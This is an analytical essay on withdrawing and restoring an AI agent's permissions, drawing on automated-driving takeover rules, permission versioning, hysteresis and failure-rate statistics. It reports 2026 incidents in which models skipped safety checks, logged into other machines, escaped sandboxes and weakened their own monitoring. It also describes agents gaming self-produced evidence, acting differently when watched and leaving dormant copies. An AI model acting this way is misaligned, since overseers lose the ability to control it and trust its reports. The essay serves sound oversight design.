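Automated cars combine a request for the driver to take over with a fallback that works even if the driver doesn't respond. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on motorways and similar roads. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over, and it must escalate the signal within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the first signal. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop in its lane, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe fault, it can begin the manoeuvre immediately.

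When the system can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 167 metres in ten seconds and another 35 metres while braking. The regulation refers to minimum risk rather than safety because a car standing in a motorway lane is still in some danger.

A fallback is needed because people who only watch a system are poorly prepared to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the cases its designers could not automate, while depriving them of the practice needed to handle them. People also cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for much more than half an hour. In plants with manual controls, operators often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for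 the process, but an operator who responds to an alarm has no such preparation.

Later researchers measured the effect in driving simulators. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) found that drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. So some drivers will not be ready after ten seconds, and others will resume control before they can drive well.

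An engineer who wakes to an alarm about a half-finished database change presumably needs much longer, because the state of a database is harder to take in than a road. The company should have a program summarize the agent's actions from the log for the engineer, because the agent's own account may be unreliable. If nobody responds within 30 minutes, the script should return the database to a safe state. Engineers should also keep doing some maintenance by hand to stay in practice. If lack of practice lengthened each review from 10 minutes to 15, the full review load after a reduction would rise from 167 hours a day to 250.

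### Permissions that outlive the reduction

Withdrawing a permission does not automatically cancel what the agent has already done with it. Shajari illustrates this with a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 of its authority and then waits in a queue. While it waits, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version number rises to 42. If the program that processes the queue treats the order as already approved, it will place a trade the agent is no longer allowed to make. If the program instead compares the version numbers, it rejects the order, and the agent must apply again under version 42.

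In this example, the trading policy produced a lower limit because the evidence had changed, though nobody had edited the policy. A system that cancelled old approvals only when someone rewrote a rule would have let the order through.

The maintenance agent's merges can also wait in a queue. If automatic tests take 40 minutes, about 28 approved changes are waiting at any moment. If a trigger then withdraws the right to merge, all of them will still reach the main copy of the code unless the merging program checks the current version number.

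The check has to be part of the action. If the program checks the version number, waits a second and then merges, the trigger may fire during that second. When one system stores both the version number and the code, it can check and merge in a single transaction, so no reduction can take effect between the two steps. A single transaction is usually impossible when the action ends at an outside service. If the agent publishes a package to a public store, the company can check just before the upload, but reducing the agent's authority later cannot recall a package that others have already downloaded.

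Shajari's prototype has one version number for all of an agent's authority, so a cut in its spending limit also cancels its waiting merges. This is wasteful but not serious, since a program can approve them again in seconds if the right to merge has not changed. It is harder to handle an engineer withdrawing approval for one change while the agent keeps its general right to merge, because the version number stays the same. Shajari proposes a second number that covers the conditions behind individual approvals. A digest would also tie each approval to the exact content of the change, so that the agent could not alter it after an engineer had accepted it. The prototype does not include the second number or a general version of the digest.

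### Evidence for giving authority back

Zhang and Zhang's rule, which allows authority to be reduced freely but requires evidence to expand it, is reasonable because a needless reduction means some work doesn't get done, while a needless expansion can let the agent do damage.

Suppose a company promises to restore an agent's permission to merge after 1,000 passing tests, and the agent can edit the tests. A hostile agent could produce the 1,000 passes whenever it liked, so this condition would not limit the harm it could do. Zhang and Zhang conclude that evidence an agent can produce itself may help a company allocate authority to a well-behaved agent, but cannot tighten the limit on the harm a badly behaved one could do. Tightening that limit requires at least one condition outside the agent's control, such as an evaluation that someone else runs or a new approval from a person.

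Evidence that an agent can be trusted with one kind of authority may not support giving it another. Shajari's example is a trading agent that qualifies to trade small amounts of a few shares but is still not allowed to borrow money or delegate trades. Similarly, if the maintenance agent's new login code is sound, that is a reason to let it merge login code again, but not to let it start subordinate agents.

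The company should also search for anything the agent left behind. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system may have installed dormant copies of itself that would start up once people relaxed their containment measures. On a smaller scale, the maintenance agent could have scheduled a program to run next month or saved a password in a code comment, and neither would affect its behaviour during a supervised trial.

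### A higher bar to regain authority than to keep it

Suppose the company withdraws the right to merge after any day on which engineers have to correct more than ten of the agent's 1,000 changes, and returns it after any day with ten or fewer. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, the agent will exceed ten corrections on about 42% of days by chance. It would lose or regain the right roughly every other day, which would make the review work hard to plan.

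Control engineers prevent this kind of oscillation with hysteresis, which means setting different thresholds for switching something on and off. A thermostat may switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Suppose the company still withdraws the right after a day with more than ten corrections but returns it only after a day with four or fewer. An agent with a 1% error rate then waits about 34 days on average to regain the right and loses it again within two or three. An agent whose error rate has fallen to 0.3% regains the right in a day or two and keeps it for about nine years on average.

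An agent with an error rate between the two levels may remain restricted, even though the company would let an agent with the same error rate keep the right if it had never lost it. The two cases differ because the earlier failure is evidence about the agent, though the restriction can seem unfair to the agent's users. Shajari suggests combining hysteresis with a waiting period and making reductions faster than restorations. The record of past reductions must be stored where the agent cannot change it. Otherwise, the agent could alter the record and regain its authority under the easier standard for agents that never lost it.

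Under Regulation 157, the driver cannot switch automated lane keeping back on after a minimum-risk manoeuvre until the car has been turned off and restarted.

### Thirty days of clean work

Daily counts of ordinary errors can show improvement quickly, but rare and serious failures take much longer to rule out. By the 3/*n* rule, reviewers need to see 30,000 tasks without a serious failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one task in 10,000 fails seriously. At 1,000 tasks a day and ten minutes of reading per task, that takes 30 days of supervised work and 5,000 hours of reading.

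Many good agents would fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. Even an agent ten times safer has about a 26% chance of failing at least once. If that failure was an ordinary mistake, the company does not have to start again. With one failure in *n* tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the wait lengthens to 47 days.

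The company can restore authority sooner for less risky work. Suppose a bad change to the documentation takes 17 hours to fix, and a review still takes ten minutes. Reviewing every change saves time only if more than about 1% of them are bad, so 300 clean changes are enough to end the reviews. An agent that makes 100 documentation changes a day can regain the right to merge them after three days.

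All these figures assume that supervised tasks are a fair sample of unsupervised ones, but they may not be. An agent may be more careful when it can detect that engineers will read its changes. Reviewers' comments may help it avoid mistakes that it would make alone. Engineers may give easier tasks to an agent they distrust. And an agent that only proposes changes never has to deal with problems after a merge, such as a conflict with another change merged a minute earlier. Shajari notes a similar limitation of simulated trading, which can show that an agent obeys its spending limits but not how it handles a live market where orders may be only partly filled.

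The company can reduce the gap by restoring authority in small steps and checking a random sample of the changes the agent merges. To keep the agent from detecting which changes are checked, the system could hold every change for the same length of time, whether or not an engineer reads it. However, if engineers read 100 merged changes a day, which is about 17 hours of work, they will need 300 days to read 30,000. The company will therefore have to restore most of the agent's authority before it has strong evidence about how the agent behaves alone.

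### How OpenAI withdrew and restored access in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one complete cycle of reducing and restoring authority. The company had allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI rated several of the incidents as low in severity. In one, OpenAI reports, the model started a second coding session with a setting that skips safety checks, although the job did not require it. In another, it found that a resource was missing, began logging in to other machines, and tried to reach machines belonging to other employees. It once issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

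OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. It also worked on the model's tendency to act without permission, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control. After testing the new system, OpenAI restored limited access.

Tests based on known incidents could teach a model to avoid only those incidents. But OpenAI reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, which is better evidence than the test scores alone. No outside body appears to have checked this. The improvements also applied to one particular setting. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, a week after its agents attacked Hugging Face from an evaluation that had no misalignment monitor running.

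That attack led OpenAI to restrict its models more broadly. It stopped its frontier models in research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then opened a more limited way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says these measures were also a response to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's critical level of cyber capability.

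OpenAI restored its workloads at different times. In mid-August, a significant number were still on hold until safer environments were ready, and OpenAI was prioritising safety and alignment work. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the largest run on 28 August. This resembles a staged restoration, in which evidence from less dangerous work is used to decide whether to resume more dangerous work, though a small run may not show how a larger one will behave.

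Anthropic also interrupted some of its work that summer, after its models had reached outside systems from misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. When a test environment is at fault, a company can check much of the repair without testing the model, for example by confirming that the environment no longer has an internet connection. That check would not show whether the model had become less willing to use one.

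OpenAI's next pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

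Trying to break the safeguards gives much stronger evidence than waiting to see whether anything goes wrong. But the tests OpenAI described were mainly about escape, and the two agents that weakened their monitoring on 3 and 6 October, within a week of the restart, did not need to escape to do so.

METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither group had verified the repairs. The restart therefore relied largely on OpenAI's judgement of its own work.

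### Who decides, and under what pressure

A program should usually make the initial reduction, because the maintenance agent does about 42 tasks an hour and a person may take an hour to respond. Gruetzemacher compares automatic interruptions of this kind to the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall sharply. Besides false alarms, there is a risk that an attacker who learns what sets off the trigger could use it to stop the agent just before an urgent security repair. This is another reason to keep the automatic response small, such as holding merges for an hour, and to have a person decide on anything larger.

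Authority can be restored automatically when the trigger was a condition outside the agent. Shajari's trading agent regained its authority without a new trial when the market returned to normal, and the maintenance agent can resume merging when an engineer comes back on call. A program can observe both conditions, and the agent has little influence over either. Automatic restoration is much riskier when the trigger was the agent's own conduct. For example, if an agent regained its authority after a week without suspicious reasoning traces, it could meet that condition by writing down less of its reasoning.

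People who decide when to restore an AI system's authority are under commercial pressure. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter standards caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, and that expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use being monitored. The maintenance company has to pay for 167 hours of review a day. The manager who pays for the review is often the one who can end it, and after two weeks without problems it is easy to argue that the original standard was too strict.

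The pressure to restore authority quickly is partly justified, because a pause delays useful work, which can include alignment research. If every reduction lasted months, engineers would also become reluctant to set triggers at all. But the company may lower its standard for restoring authority without admitting it. It can guard against this by writing the conditions for restoration before any trigger fires, and by requiring approval from someone whose budget does not fund the reviews.

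Suppose a manager asks to restore merging after 12 clean days instead of 30. The 12,000 clean tasks support an upper bound of one serious failure per 4,000 tasks. At that rate, spending ten minutes reviewing each change takes more time than it saves if a failure would take less than about 667 hours to repair. The company can let the agent merge those changes and keep reviewing the rest. If the manager wants the agent to merge the rest too, the record should include the manager's name and the risk they accepted.
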